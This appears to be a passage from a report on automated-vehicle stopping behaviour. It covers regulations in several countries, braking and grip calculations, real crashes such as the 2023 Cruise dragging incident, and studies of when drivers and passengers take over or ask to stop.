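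Croatia has had a similar role in national law since December 2024. Its on-board operator can also order a safe, slow manoeuvre after the vehicle has stopped, according to *Automated Driving Roles*. This partly addresses Koopman's concern about passengers endangered by a stationary car. If a shuttle stops next to a burning vehicle, for example, the operator can have it move away. A passenger alone in a driverless taxi has no operator on board to give that order.

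The United States has addressed the issue through rules on the car's equipment. In 2016, NHTSA accepted that the software was the driver in a Google design with no human controls, but only for that design. The brake standard remained an obstacle because it called for a pedal operated by foot. A 2022 rule adapted other standards to vehicles without manual controls, as Butcher (2022) reported, but it covered occupant protection in a crash, not brakes. NHTSA's June 2026 proposal would close that gap, but unless it becomes final, a manufacturer that leaves out the pedal needs an exemption.

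The UN's global technical regulation does not automatically change any of this. Countries that belong to the underlying agreement are expected to start the process of adopting all or part of the regulation, but they can decline if they explain why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). In that notice, NHTSA asked the public whether the draft conflicted with US safety standards. The agency has also begun updating its guidance on automated driving, with possible chapters on how people interact with the vehicle and on accessible design. Because the guidance is voluntary, NHTSA could use it to recommend a stop button that blind passengers can find, but not to require one.

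California adds its own rules through permits. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, test drivers must watch the road, how the steering and brakes respond, and what the system is doing, and they must be able to take over immediately whenever safety requires it. These duties apply to trained employees and give paying passengers no control over the brakes. Companies that test without a driver have separate duties, including on remote communication.

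Germany's Road Traffic Act comes closest to the first view. It requires that the driver of a car with automated functions be able to override or switch off the system manually at any time. This requirement is hard to reconcile with the clauses in Regulation 157 that let a car suppress braking or delay switching off. The right also belongs only to the driver, so it does not help a passenger in a driverless vehicle.

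China based its mandatory standard on the UN's global technical regulation but made the technical requirements more detailed. The standard covers Level 3 and Level 4 and divides vehicle occupants into drivers, fallback users and passengers. A Level 3 system must be able to change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre. The ministry responsible also planned stronger requirements for training and informing users, to prevent misuse and abuse, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). That could help fallback users who do not realise that braking without holding the wheel may leave the system switched on.

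Britain's Automated Vehicles Act places responsibility mainly on companies. An authorised self-driving entity is responsible for how the vehicle drives. According to *Automated Driving Roles*, when nobody aboard is a user-in-charge, a separate licensed operator must detect and respond to problems during the trip. That duty could cover a passenger who is ill, frightened or surrounded by smoke. In principle, an operator might meet it with a stop button, a call centre or cabin cameras, but only the button would let the passenger initiate a stop without waiting for someone else to agree.

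## When braking or stopping makes the car less safe

Current rules mostly leave manufacturers to work out when a stop would do more harm than good. Braking can itself cause a crash or throw people around inside the car. Gentler braking reduces those risks, but even a smooth stop can leave the car on a railway line or in the path of a lorry.

### The car behind

Two cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), 30 m apart. That gap is one second of travel, which is short for a motorway. The front car brakes at *a*₁. The driver behind reacts after *τ* = 1.5 s and then brakes at *a*₂ = 7 m/s². From then on, while both cars are still moving, the gap in metres after *t* seconds is

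*gap* = 30 − ½*a*₁*t*² + ½*a*₂(*t* − *τ*)²

The starting speed drops out because both cars share it.

If the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the cars collide after about 3.1 s. The closing speed is then *a*₁*t* − *a*₂(*t* − *τ*), or 25.1 − 11.5 = 13.6 m/s, which is about 49 km/h. Most of that difference builds up in the 1.5 s before the driver behind starts braking, when the front car slows by 43 km/h.

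If the front car brakes at 3 m/s² instead, the driver behind soon matches its speed, and the gap never falls below about 24 m. But the front car's stopping distance, *v*²/(2*a*₁), rises from 56 m to 150 m, so it will hit any solid object less than 150 m ahead.

The limit lies between these two cases. The car behind needs 30 × 1.5 + 30²/(2 × 7) ≈ 109 m to stop, and it has the 30 m gap plus the front car's stopping distance. The front car avoids being hit from behind if it takes at least 79 m to stop, which means braking no harder than about 5.7 m/s². The table adds a solid object 70 m ahead.

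| Front car's braking | Distance to stop | Car behind | Object 70 m ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | 150 m | Stays at least 24 m back | Front car hits it at 79 km/h |
| 5 m/s² | 90 m | Stays at least 10 m back | Front car hits it at 51 km/h |
| 5.6 m/s² | 80 m | Stops about 1 m short | Front car hits it at 39 km/h |
| 8 m/s² | 56 m | Hits the front car at a closing speed of 49 km/h | Front car can stop short of it |

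If an object is more than 79 m away, the front car can avoid both collisions. Between 56 m and 79 m, braking can prevent either collision but not both. At less than 56 m, the front car can't stop in time, but braking hard still makes the impact less severe.

Which collision is worse depends partly on the vehicles' weights. When two equally heavy cars collide and stay together, each changes speed by half the closing speed, which here is a change of about 25 km/h for the front car. Hitting an immovable object at 39 km/h is harsher, so braking hard is better for the people in the front car if the object is real. If the vehicle behind is a lorry 20 times as heavy, the front car's speed changes by about 47 km/h and braking hard loses its advantage.

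If the driver behind is distracted and takes 2 s to react, the limit falls to 4.8 m/s² and the front car needs 94 m to stop. The van in the motorway case is closer, with a gap of 10 m. With the original reaction time, the limit is then about 3.9 m/s² and the front car needs 115 m to stop.

A car could also brake at 3 m/s² for the first 1.5 s and at 8 m/s² after that. In the 30 m example, this avoids the collision from behind and stops the car in 82 m, hardly farther than steady braking at the limit. It also gives the software another 1.5 s to examine the object before braking hard, which seems worthwhile when the software is unsure about the object and the object is far enough away.

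In May 2024, US regulators began investigating Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, after two of its test cars braked suddenly and motorcyclists hit them from behind and were hurt, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌亚马逊自动驾驶翻车！安全员变身试验品* (2026), a Chinese news report. Zoox recalled 258 vehicles in March 2025 to correct their braking, and the regulators later closed the case after concluding that new software had solved the problem. Motorcyclists have no crumple zone, so a crash like this can cause serious injury even at a modest closing speed.

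### Bends, ice and swerves

A tyre has a limited amount of grip, which it shares between slowing the car and turning it. If *G* is the greatest acceleration the tyres can provide in any direction, *b* the braking and *c* the cornering, then roughly

*b*² + *c*² ≤ *G*²

Cornering requires a lateral acceleration of *c* = *v*²/*r*, where *r* is the radius of the bend. At 30 m/s on a bend of 250 m radius, that is 3.6 m/s². On a dry road, where grip allows a total acceleration of *G* = 8 m/s², the car can still brake at about 7.1 m/s². On a wet road with *G* = 5 m/s², it can brake at 3.5 m/s². On packed snow with *G* = 3 m/s², it can't follow the bend at that speed even without braking.

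A passenger who brakes hard in a wet bend needs more grip than the tyres can provide. Anti-lock brakes can't create grip, so the car may run wide. Braking also shifts weight onto the front wheels. In a car with its centre of mass 0.55 m above the road and its axles 2.8 m apart, braking at 8 m/s² moves about 16% of the car's weight forward. If the weight was evenly split, the rear tyres lose about a third of their load and much of their grip, which can start a spin. Stability control corrects many such spins, but it is also limited by the available grip.

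On ice with *G* = 1 m/s², a car needs about 96 m to stop from 50 km/h, compared with 12 m on a dry road. Once the brakes have reached the limit of the tyres' grip, the passenger can do little to shorten either distance by pressing the pedal harder. If the ice is under the wheels on only one side, braking also turns the car towards the dry side, because the tyres there brake harder. The software can counter this by steering, or by braking less on the side with more grip, which lengthens the stop.

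Braking during a swerve can cause a crash that the swerve alone would have avoided. At 30 m/s, a car that turns at 5 m/s² can move 3 m sideways in about 1.5 s and 46 m of road, which is less than the 56 m it needs to stop. Halfway through, it is moving sideways at 3.9 m/s and needs the same grip to straighten up. If a passenger presses the stop control at that point and braking uses 7.5 of the available 8 m/s², only 2.8 m/s² remains for steering, because the two forces act at right angles. The car then drifts about 1.2 m farther than planned, which may be enough to hit a barrier or a car in the next lane.

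Sudden braking during a swerve is dangerous if the software has not planned for it, so the car has a sound reason to finish the swerve before it responds to the brake pedal. The delay would last less than a second. The car can still brake while swerving if it plans for both from the start, because it can then use the tyres' grip efficiently.

### Convoys with short gaps

Some automated vehicles could travel in platoons, closely spaced convoys in which each vehicle sends a radio signal to the others when it brakes. If two vehicles are travelling 10 m apart at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with a radio delay of 0.1 s, and both brake equally hard, the gap shrinks by only 2.5 m. But if the front vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear one can manage only 6 m/s², they collide after 2.9 s at a closing speed of 23 km/h.

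Fast communication doesn't remove the danger of a collision when the vehicles' brakes, tyres or loads differ. Limiting the front vehicle's braking to 6 m/s² avoids the collision but increases its stopping distance from 39 m to 52 m. If the radio fails, a human driver who takes over the rear vehicle and reacts after 1.5 s covers 37.5 m before braking, nearly four times the gap between the vehicles.

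A passenger's brake pedal is most dangerous in a convoy, because pressing it in one vehicle affects every vehicle behind. The press has to be signaled to the whole convoy at once, and the vehicles have to slow together at a rate that the one with the weakest brakes can match. If the passenger is braking because of smoke or illness, the vehicle can then leave the convoy and stop by itself. A solid object ahead may not allow time for that, so designers have to choose a gap between vehicles that lets the whole convoy make an emergency stop.

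### People who fall inside the vehicle

Hard braking can injure people even without a collision. By a simple calculation, someone standing stiffly, with a centre of mass 1 m above the floor and 12 cm behind the front of the feet, starts to topple when the vehicle slows at about 1.2 m/s². People can usually withstand more by bending their knees, taking a step or grabbing a rail, but an emergency stop at 8 m/s² is nearly seven times the calculated threshold.

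Sudden stops can make seated passengers fall too. On 20 February 2020, a driverless shuttle in Columbus, Ohio, stopped suddenly from 7.1 mph (about 11 km/h), and a passenger slipped from a seat to the floor. Smart Columbus (2020), the city programme that ran the service, traced the stop to a slight deviation in the steering. Inside Unmanned Systems reported that the passenger went to hospital with knee and leg pain.

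The federal regulator suspended passenger service on 16 shuttles of the same make in ten states, according to Insurance Journal's *Self-Driving EasyMile Shuttles Suspended After Passenger Injury in Ohio* (2020). The manufacturer, EasyMile, defended the stop as "the safest response" in a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive (2020), adding that subways and trams can brake more abruptly.

The shuttle was moving so slowly that a gentler stop would have added little to its stopping distance. If it braked at 5 m/s², it stopped in about 1 m. At 1.2 m/s², it would have needed about 4 m. A steering fault is a good reason to stop soon, but with no obstacle in those 4 m, it doesn't justify braking hard enough to throw someone off a seat. The hard braking also explains how the passenger fell. If a smooth seat slows an unbelted person at only 3 m/s² while the shuttle slows at 5 m/s², the person slides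 about 0.7 m forward, more than the depth of most seats.

Smart Columbus planned adjustments that would make sudden stops rarer but not eliminate them, and supported adding seat belts and better instructions for passengers. Seat belts are probably more dependable than the adjustments, because they also protect passengers when a sudden stop is necessary.

Belts don't prevent every injury. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) reports that test drivers for Zoox and Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, suffered at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025. The figures come from US workplace safety records that the news site TechCrunch obtained. One Waymo test driver took 175 days off work after the car braked hard for children in its path. According to 凤凰网, the injuries included sprains, back pain and whiplash, with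 16 at Waymo's driving contractor and up to eight at Zoox.

These records don't include the distance driven, so they can't show whether automated cars injure their occupants more often than human drivers do. They also cover people working in test vehicles, who spend far longer in the cars than paying passengers. Richman reports that Zoox test drivers were still complaining of hard braking in July 2026, mostly when the system detected something that wasn't there. Such braking is more troubling than the stop for the children, which left someone with a bad back but may have saved a life.

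When responding to a stop request, a car can check whether its passengers have fastened their belts, and a shuttle can use cabin cameras to check whether anyone is standing. If the stop is for a sick passenger or a strange noise, braking at 1 or 2 m/s² protects passengers better than an emergency stop. The vehicle should still brake hard for a child in the road, even if someone falls.

### Stopped in a live lane

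Once the car has stopped on a motorway, the main danger is the speed of approaching traffic. A driver travelling at 30 m/s needs 109 m to react and stop, as in the rear-end example. If a lorry hides the stationary car until it is 80 m away, the driver hits it at about 73 km/h, compared with a closing speed of 49 km/h in the earlier collision. The danger also lasts much longer than the braking. In a lane that carries 1,200 vehicles an hour, 200 drivers have to notice and avoid the car in ten minutes, although a queue will protect it once traffic has slowed.

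A car that stops on a freeway can be hit much harder from behind than one that keeps moving. On 13 May 2024, a speeding car struck a Waymo from behind on a Los Angeles freeway, injuring both the test driver and the other driver, according to The Machine Record's *A speeding car struck a Waymo vehicle in autonomous mode from behind*. The test driver then took control and stopped on the shoulder. Waymo put the other car's speed at about 86 mph, where the limit was 65. If the Waymo was travelling at the limit, the closing speed was about 21 mph. If it had been stationary, the closing speed would have been about 86 mph, with about 17 times the energy.

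Drivers also run into automated cars that have stopped for ordinary reasons. In June 2026, a fast-moving SUV hit a Waymo waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, Arizona, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries. That September, a car hit another Waymo stopped at a light in Atlanta, and a passenger in the Waymo alleged a moderate injury. The Machine Record has separate entries for the two crashes, both titled *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*.

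Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and caused an injury or set off an airbag. Many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. The fleet probably drove more than 100 million miles in that period. The 78 crashes include some in which the Waymo was moving, and none of these reports gives the rate at which cars stopped in a live lane get hit, which would be the most useful number here. They do show that drivers behind a car can't be relied on to be attentive, even at a red light, where everyone should expect to stop.

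The largest recent example of cars stopping in live lanes is the failure of Baidu's Apollo Go taxis in Wuhan on 31 March 2026. Between 80 and 100 cars stopped on main roads, including two ring roads, and several vehicles behind could not avoid them, according to 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026). That report attributes the stops to a lost connection to Baidu's cloud, which made each car carry out its minimal risk manoeuvre and stop where it was. Police reported no injuries and suspected a system fault, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). By September, Baidu had not publicly explained the cause in detail.

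A single car stopped in its lane is a hazard, but other drivers can often steer around it, whereas dozens stopped together block the lanes and the routes help would use. If a lost connection was the cause, many of those cars probably still had working brakes, steering and sensors and could have driven to the roadside. A draft of China's mandatory standard, completed that June, requires the car to handle a lost connection with its own onboard system.

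In *Automated vehicles*, Kröger and Brettin (2026) examine what should happen after a car reaches a minimal risk condition. They compiled nearly 30 reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre, including power failure, flash ice and incorrect behaviour by occupants. In two brainstorming sessions with at most eight experts, they drew scenario trees for five of these reasons. Each tree follows a series of yes-or-no questions to different outcomes. They also compared stops in a lane and on the shoulder, on motorways and on slower roads.

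They conclude that the shoulder is usually the least risky place to stop on a motorway, and that there is a strong reason to move a car that has stopped in a lane. But a damaged car could swerve into a faster lane as it moves, the remote operator could lose the connection halfway, and drivers who have begun to steer around the car may not expect it to set off. On urban and rural roads, staying in the lane is less dangerous because the difference in speed is smaller.

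Kröger and Brettin's analysis is careful expert reasoning, not a measurement. They state that the risk levels in their diagrams are only illustrative, and they assign no probabilities to their questions. Their most useful suggestion may be that a car should not drive automatically where a minimal risk manoeuvre would leave it in an unacceptable place. On a long bridge without a shoulder, for example, designers would have to plan the stop before allowing the trip.

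### Rails, tunnels and water

At a level crossing, briefly delaying a passenger's emergency stop can keep the car from stopping on the track. At 30 km/h, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in a little over 4 m, so if a passenger presses stop as the front wheels reach the rails, the car ends up on the track. If the crossing is 10 m wide and the car 4.5 m long, the car needs about 1.7 s to clear the far side at the same speed. A train at 100 km/h that brakes at 1 m/s² needs nearly 390 m to stop. The car should stop before the crossing if it can, and otherwise continue until its rear is clear. It also shouldn't enter until there is room on the other side, because a car stuck in a queue across the rails can't drive clear, whatever its braking policy.

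If a car catches fire in a tunnel, driving out is usually safer than stopping, as the two Hokuriku Tunnel fires suggest. At 80 km/h, a car 1 km from the exit needs 45 s to reach open air. Many road tunnels have no shoulder, so a stopped car also blocks the vehicles behind it, possibly in the same smoke. But 45 s is a long time to spend in a burning cabin, and the car may fail on the way. If it can't reach the exit, it is better to stop in a lay-by near an emergency door than in the next clear stretch of lane.

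The timing of a stop matters especially in floodwater. A car with a floor 4 m long and 1.7 m wide displaces about 680 kg of water for every 10 cm that the water rises above its underside. If little water leaks in, a 1,700 kg car floats when the water is about 25 cm above its underside. The tyres lose grip well before that because the water carries part of the car's weight, and a current can push the car sideways.

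The car should stop before it enters water of unknown depth. If a stop request leaves it standing in the water, the passenger may be trapped as the water rises. Backing out along the same path is often the best option while the tyres still grip, because the car has just measured that route by driving it. But its sensors may not recognise the water. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* reported that Waymo recalled cars in 2026 over a flaw that let them drive through flooded roads. A passenger who sees the flood first needs the car to stop promptly, while it is still on dry road.

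### Roads that other people need

A stopped car can endanger people elsewhere by blocking emergency crews. After a 2026 shooting in Austin, Texas, left three people dead and 14 in hospital, a driverless taxi stopped in the road and obstructed an ambulance crew on its way to the scene. The car hit nobody, and any passengers were probably safe.

Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, use this case to argue that a minimal risk condition protects against collisions but does not guarantee that the car stays out of the way. They collected 11 incidents from news reports, city documents and a California legislative hearing, and sorted them by which part of the driving system fell short. Control fell short in seven incidents, planning in six and perception in five, with several incidents counted in two categories.

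The incidents include about ten taxis that stopped together in narrow San Francisco streets, and cars in Austin that pulled over in severe weather but stopped where they still partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. Tandon and colleagues review remedies including software that recognises a police officer's gestures and remote staff who can guide the car away.

The collection supports the claim that stopping can do harm, but it can't be used to estimate how often that happens. Tandon and colleagues call it a small sample and say that companies and public bodies report incidents inconsistently. Five of the 11 entries come from the same hearing, and another involves a delivery robot. In at least two, the problem was that a car kept moving, once through an emergency scene and once away from police officers. A stronger study would count all the stops in one city over a fixed period and record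 how many delayed an emergency vehicle.

*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) goes further, stating that a vehicle that acts without analysing its surroundings isn't performing a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it happens to end in a safe place. By that standard, a car that always stops in its lane when a passenger presses a button is making an emergency stop, even if its designers call it a minimal risk manoeuvre.

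Even a stop at the kerb can be dangerous when people get out. Futurism describes a lawsuit by a cyclist who alleges that a Waymo stopped illegally in a bike lane and a passenger's opening door threw her into a second Waymo. She reports brain and spine injuries. A frightened passenger is likely to open the door quickly, so after pulling over, the car has to check for cyclists and warn the passenger.

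Roadworks remove some of the places where a car might pull over. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after three cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame and another tried to get round Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. Nobody was hurt, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). A car that fails to recognise a closure may treat a coned-off lane as a good place to stop because it has no traffic, even though workers may be standing in it.

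### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was waiting beside a Nissan at a red light in San Francisco. After the light changed, a pedestrian crossed against the signal, passed through the taxi's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan. The Nissan hit her at about 35 km/h and knocked her into the taxi's path. The taxi then hit her at about 30 km/h, and its front wheel ran over her.

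*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened next, using investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. Times are measured from the moment the taxi hit the pedestrian.

- **1.78 s:** The taxi stopped, with the pedestrian underneath.
- **1.83 s:** It set off again to pull over, and began to drag her.
- **Within 5 s:** Remote staff connected to the taxi, which was still moving.
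- **5.8 s:** The software detected a wheel slipping against the pedestrian's legs and began to slow the taxi.
- **8.8 s:** The taxi stopped for good, having dragged her about 6 m at up to 12 km/h.

If the wheel had not slipped, the taxi might have continued for up to 30 m. The pedestrian was severely injured but survived, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

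Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reported that the engineering firm Exponent found three errors that led the taxi to drive on after the crash. The software lost track of the pedestrian, misidentified which part of the taxi had hit her and was wrong about the taxi's location. It therefore treated the crash as a side impact, after which moving out of the lane would have been reasonable. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose report Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, described the crash as Cruise's first pedestrian injury in over five million miles. The developers thus had little experience of what the sensors would detect after such a collision.

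Staying stopped would clearly have been better. The speed limit was 25 mph (40 km/h), so a stationary taxi posed a modest risk to other traffic, and a few minutes' delay would have mattered very little. Koopman suggests that earlier criticism of stranded Cruise taxis may have encouraged a design that cleared the lane quickly. Koopman recommends that after any detected collision, the car wait briefly for remote staff and not move until it has located every nearby pedestrian, including anyone underneath it.

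Koopman's timeline shows that the taxi had already stopped, and that it caused the further injury by trying to reach a better place. Tandon and colleagues attribute the added harm partly to a sudden stop, although their own table correctly describes the dragging. EU rules let a fully automated vehicle leave a minimal risk condition only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause has gone. That rule might not have prevented the further injury, because the software treated the first stop as a step towards a minimal risk condition, and its own checks were wrong.

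The taxi was empty, so no passenger could have intervened. A passenger might have felt the wheel go over the woman, or heard people shouting, and wanted the taxi to stay where it was. A button that only triggers a safe stop would not have helped, because the taxi was already making what it had computed to be a safe stop. To prevent the dragging, the control would have had to keep the stopped taxi from moving, and the passenger would have had a twentieth of a second to use it. An automatic hold after a collision is therefore the better safeguard, with a passenger control as a backup if the car starts to move.

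### Choosing the response

The responses below are judgements drawn from the arithmetic and the cases, and road tests could well change some of them.

| Situation | Usually the safest response | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Solid object ahead, nobody close behind | Brake as hard as the tyres allow | A clear lane beside the car, if the object is too near for braking |
| Doubtful object ahead, vehicle close behind | Brake within the limit set by the gap behind | Brake harder if the object proves solid |
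| Wet or icy bend | Keep steering and brake within the remaining grip | None, since harder braking risks a slide |
| Swerve already under way | Straighten up, then brake | A manoeuvre that planned for both from the start |
| Closely spaced convoy | Slow together at a rate every vehicle can match, then leave the convoy and stop | An obstacle too close for a gentle stop |
| Illness or a strange noise, with people standing or unbelted | Start slowing gently at once and pull over nearby | A person or solid object in the road |
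| Motorway lane, car still working | Continue to a shoulder or exit | Fire or a failure that makes driving on more dangerous |
| Level crossing | Stop before the rails, or clear them completely | A car that can't move, which people should leave at once |
| Smoke or fire in a tunnel | Drive out | A car that can't reach the exit, which should stop near an emergency door |
| Floodwater | Stop before entering, or back out early | A shorter way out that the car knows to be shallow |
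| Emergency crews nearby | Leave their route open and follow their directions | A person under or against the car |
| Collision with a person or unidentified object | Stay still until someone has checked around and under the car | An immediate threat such as fire or an approaching train, and then only with a clear path |

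## How well people judge when to stop an automated car

The safest response to a hazard often depends on things a passenger can't see or has no time to work out. How much a car should defer to a passenger who wants to stop therefore depends partly on how often passengers are right about stopping. Most of the relevant experiments involve people in the driver's seat, who are probably better than passengers at judging when to stop.

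### Taking over when the car could cope

In *What Makes Conditional Automation Drivers Decide to Intervene?*, Muslim, Abe and colleagues (2024) tested 23 people in a driving simulator at the Japan Automobile Research Institute. A simulated Level 3 car drove at 40 km/h along a residential street with one lane each way. A parked vehicle blocked its lane, so the car had to use the oncoming lane to get past. The participants were fallback users and didn't have to watch the road.

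Each person went through 12 versions of the scene. The parked vehicle stood in the centre of the lane or slightly to the left, there was or wasn't another car in front, and oncoming traffic was absent, near or far away. If the road was clear, the automated car slowed down and overtook without stopping. Otherwise it stopped and waited for a gap. Participants knew that the car would never ask them to take over and that they could take over whenever they felt the need. They didn't know that it could handle every version by itself.

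Participants took over in 57 of the 276 runs (21%), by braking and taking the wheel. Just over half of these takeovers came as the car approached the parked vehicle, and another 32% as it moved into the oncoming lane. Oncoming traffic had the most influence on whether people took over. They did so in 8 of 92 runs with no oncoming vehicle, 15 of 92 with one nearby and 34 of 92 with one far away. They doubted that the car could detect distant vehicles, and some complained that its display didn't show them. In another 108 runs, participants wanted to take over but didn't.

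The experiment was designed so that none of the 57 takeovers was necessary. Muslim and colleagues warn that such takeovers could be risky, but did not measure whether these ones were. Participants moved the car sideways more sharply than the automated system did, though still within the normal range for safe overtaking. The experiment shows that people often take over needlessly when a scene is ambiguous, but not that this causes crashes.

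Participants also did not always brake because they wanted to stop. Some found the car too slow or cautious, and when the oncoming vehicle was far away, those who took over got past the parked vehicle sooner than the car would have. They probably braked just to take over and get moving, so a car that treated every press as a request to stop would have responded wrongly.

Every run presented a dilemma, so the 21% figure can't be taken as a rate for ordinary trips. All the participants were researchers at the institute, and their knowledge of how automated cars fail may have made them unusually suspicious. Only one was a woman. The car also never missed a real danger, so the experiment can't show how often people would notice one that the car had missed.

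### Takeovers on real roads

Recordings of everyday driving include real dangers. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 people using Level 2 driver assistance, mainly in North America. These drivers were supposed to be watching the road. Wang and Zhou excluded takeovers for planned turns, lane changes and stops at lights or signs, which left 6,206.

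In 2,031 of those, the car was still closing in on a vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

The drivers did not necessarily make things worse. They often stepped in while the danger was growing, and braking takes time to have an effect. A gap closing at 10 m/s shrinks by another 12 m in 1.2 seconds if the brakes have not yet begun to slow the car. A correct decision to brake may therefore come too late to prevent a crash.

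The drivers' decisions also seem to have had some basis in how the car was behaving. Wang and Zhou modelled how people brake after taking over, then used the model to estimate how a human would have braked just before. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead faster than it would have been under the estimated human braking. For example, if a car is 50 m behind another and closing in at 5 m/s when a human driver would, according to the model, have slowed it to 4.5 m/s, the odds of a takeover in the next quarter of a second are about 20% higher. However, adding this measure only slightly improved how well takeovers could be predicted.

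Wang and Zhou also reviewed 749 takeovers that looked dangerous. In 97 of them (13%), a vehicle visible in the video was missing from the recorded data, appeared in it late or didn't match it. These drivers may have seen something that the car missed, although the recordings can't show what the manufacturer's own system had detected. The 97 cases are 0.6% of all 16,446 takeovers. Neither percentage is a sound estimate of how often a person who brakes has seen a danger that the car missed, because the researchers chose the 749 cases for looking dangerous and did not check the rest in the same way.

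Many takeovers have nothing to do with danger. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier road study in which drivers recorded why they had overridden a cruise control that adjusts its speed to the road ahead. Most often they preferred a different speed, for example in a bend or where the speed limit changed, with no other traffic involved. Individual drivers also stepped in consistently at some bends but not at similar ones.

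Schwager and colleagues then had 43 people drive the same simulated route several times with a version that learned from their corrections. Participants were more satisfied with this version and stepped in less often than with the standard one. The software assumes that people correct the car too late and too strongly, so on the next drive it applies each pedal correction earlier and changes the car's speed only about halfway to the one the driver chose.

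A taxi passenger who thinks the car is taking a bend too fast might likewise press a stop button if it is the only control available. A control that briefly slows the car, like the pause described earlier, would probably prevent many of these stops, so the remaining stops would be better evidence of danger.

### Drivers who resist an automatic swerve

Three experiments at the German Aerospace Center tested whether a car should ignore its driver's steering during an emergency swerve. Hesse, Schieben and colleagues describe them in *Interaction design for automation initiated steering manoeuvres for collision avoidance*. They had seen in earlier work that drivers tend to hold the wheel still or steer against the car. In each experiment, an obstacle appeared too late for braking alone to prevent a crash. In a separate run, the car swerved for no reason. The researchers counted this false swerve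 as under control if the car moved no more than 0.85 m sideways.

| Experiment | Driver's steering during the swerve | Crashes avoided | False swerves kept under control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, 100 km/h | Always has an effect | 12 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Test track, 50 km/h (30 km/h for the false swerve) | Always has an effect | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Test track, same speeds | Ignored for at least 0.5 seconds | 14 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
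| Simulator, 100 km/h | Ignored until the driver turns the wheel more than 22 degrees against the swerve | 37 of 42 | 0 of 42 |

Another 40 people faced the obstacle without any automatic steering, and all of them crashed.

The test-track car used electronic steering, so the software could disconnect the steering wheel from the road wheels. After half a second, the driver could regain control by steering against the car's swerve, and after 0.8 seconds the car reconnected the steering wheel automatically. Disconnecting the steering wheel prevented nearly every crash but made every false swerve uncontrollable.

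The last experiment was meant to combine the benefits of both designs. All 42 drivers steered hard enough against the false swerve to regain control, so they had recognised that something was wrong. But this took them about 0.7 seconds on average, during which a car at 100 km/h travels about 19 m, and the car moved 1.7 to 2 m sideways. Letting drivers override the system did little good because the car had already left its lane.

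Which design is better depends on how often the car swerves by mistake. If a crash and an uncontrolled false swerve are equally harmful, the test-track figures imply that ignoring the driver is better when fewer than about 48% of swerves are false. That threshold could be hard to meet because real emergencies are rare, and a system that looks for them on every trip could produce more false swerves than real ones. Hesse and colleagues concluded that the designs they tested would need extremely high reliability.

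The test-track drivers who crashed had tried to avoid the obstacle by braking, when only steering would have worked. People may therefore brake out of habit when they see danger, even when braking is the wrong response. Hesse and colleagues left open whether pressing the brake should cancel an automatic swerve or have no effect until the swerve is over. The earlier tyre-grip calculation favours finishing the swerve, but their experiments did not test this. All their participants were driving and holding the wheel. A passenger in the back can't resist the steering, but could still press a stop button halfway through a swerve.

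### Passengers in a virtual taxi

The most detailed study of people with no role in driving is the UK Department for Transport's *User requirements to enable passengers of automated passenger services* (2025). Lacuna Agency, a research company, carried it out with Loughborough University. The 91 participants came from the English Midlands and had a wide range of ages, disabilities and backgrounds. They included 10 children aged 8 to 17, who took part with their parents.

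Participants sat in a virtual self-driving taxi, either alone or in groups of four. Each person experienced three of six emergencies. The emergencies lasted 10 to 15 seconds, and the researchers repeated them. A moderator asked what was happening, whether it was an emergency and what the participant would need to do, and then led a longer discussion.

| Emergency | What participants proposed |
|---|---|
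| A pedestrian tries to open the door at a red light | Lock the doors and talk through an intercom, tell the car to drive away, or get out on the other side |
| A stranger sharing the taxi falls ill | Stop and get out, or help the stranger, call the emergency services or redirect the taxi to a hospital |
| The taxi drives past its stop at a library | Let it find another stopping place, or stop it and get out |
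| Flooding and a barricade block the road | Find out what is happening, ask for another route, or get out |
| The taxi catches fire and its doors fail to open | Stop it if it is still moving, then escape through a door or window |
| Another vehicle hits the taxi from behind at a red light | Stay inside with the doors locked, or get out, check for injuries and record the damage |

Stopping the car came up in the illness, missed-stop and fire scenarios. In the other three, the taxi was already stationary. Some people in the pedestrian scenario wanted it to drive away, as in Koopman's examples of passengers trapped by a car that won't move.

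People wanted to stop for different reasons. When the stranger fell ill, some wanted to get out before knowing how serious it was, because they did not want to be involved. At the library, some would have used an emergency stop to avoid being taken farther from their destination, while others trusted the car to resolve the problem. Only the fire clearly required an immediate stop. An operator that only counted button presses would therefore count inconveniences along with emergencies.

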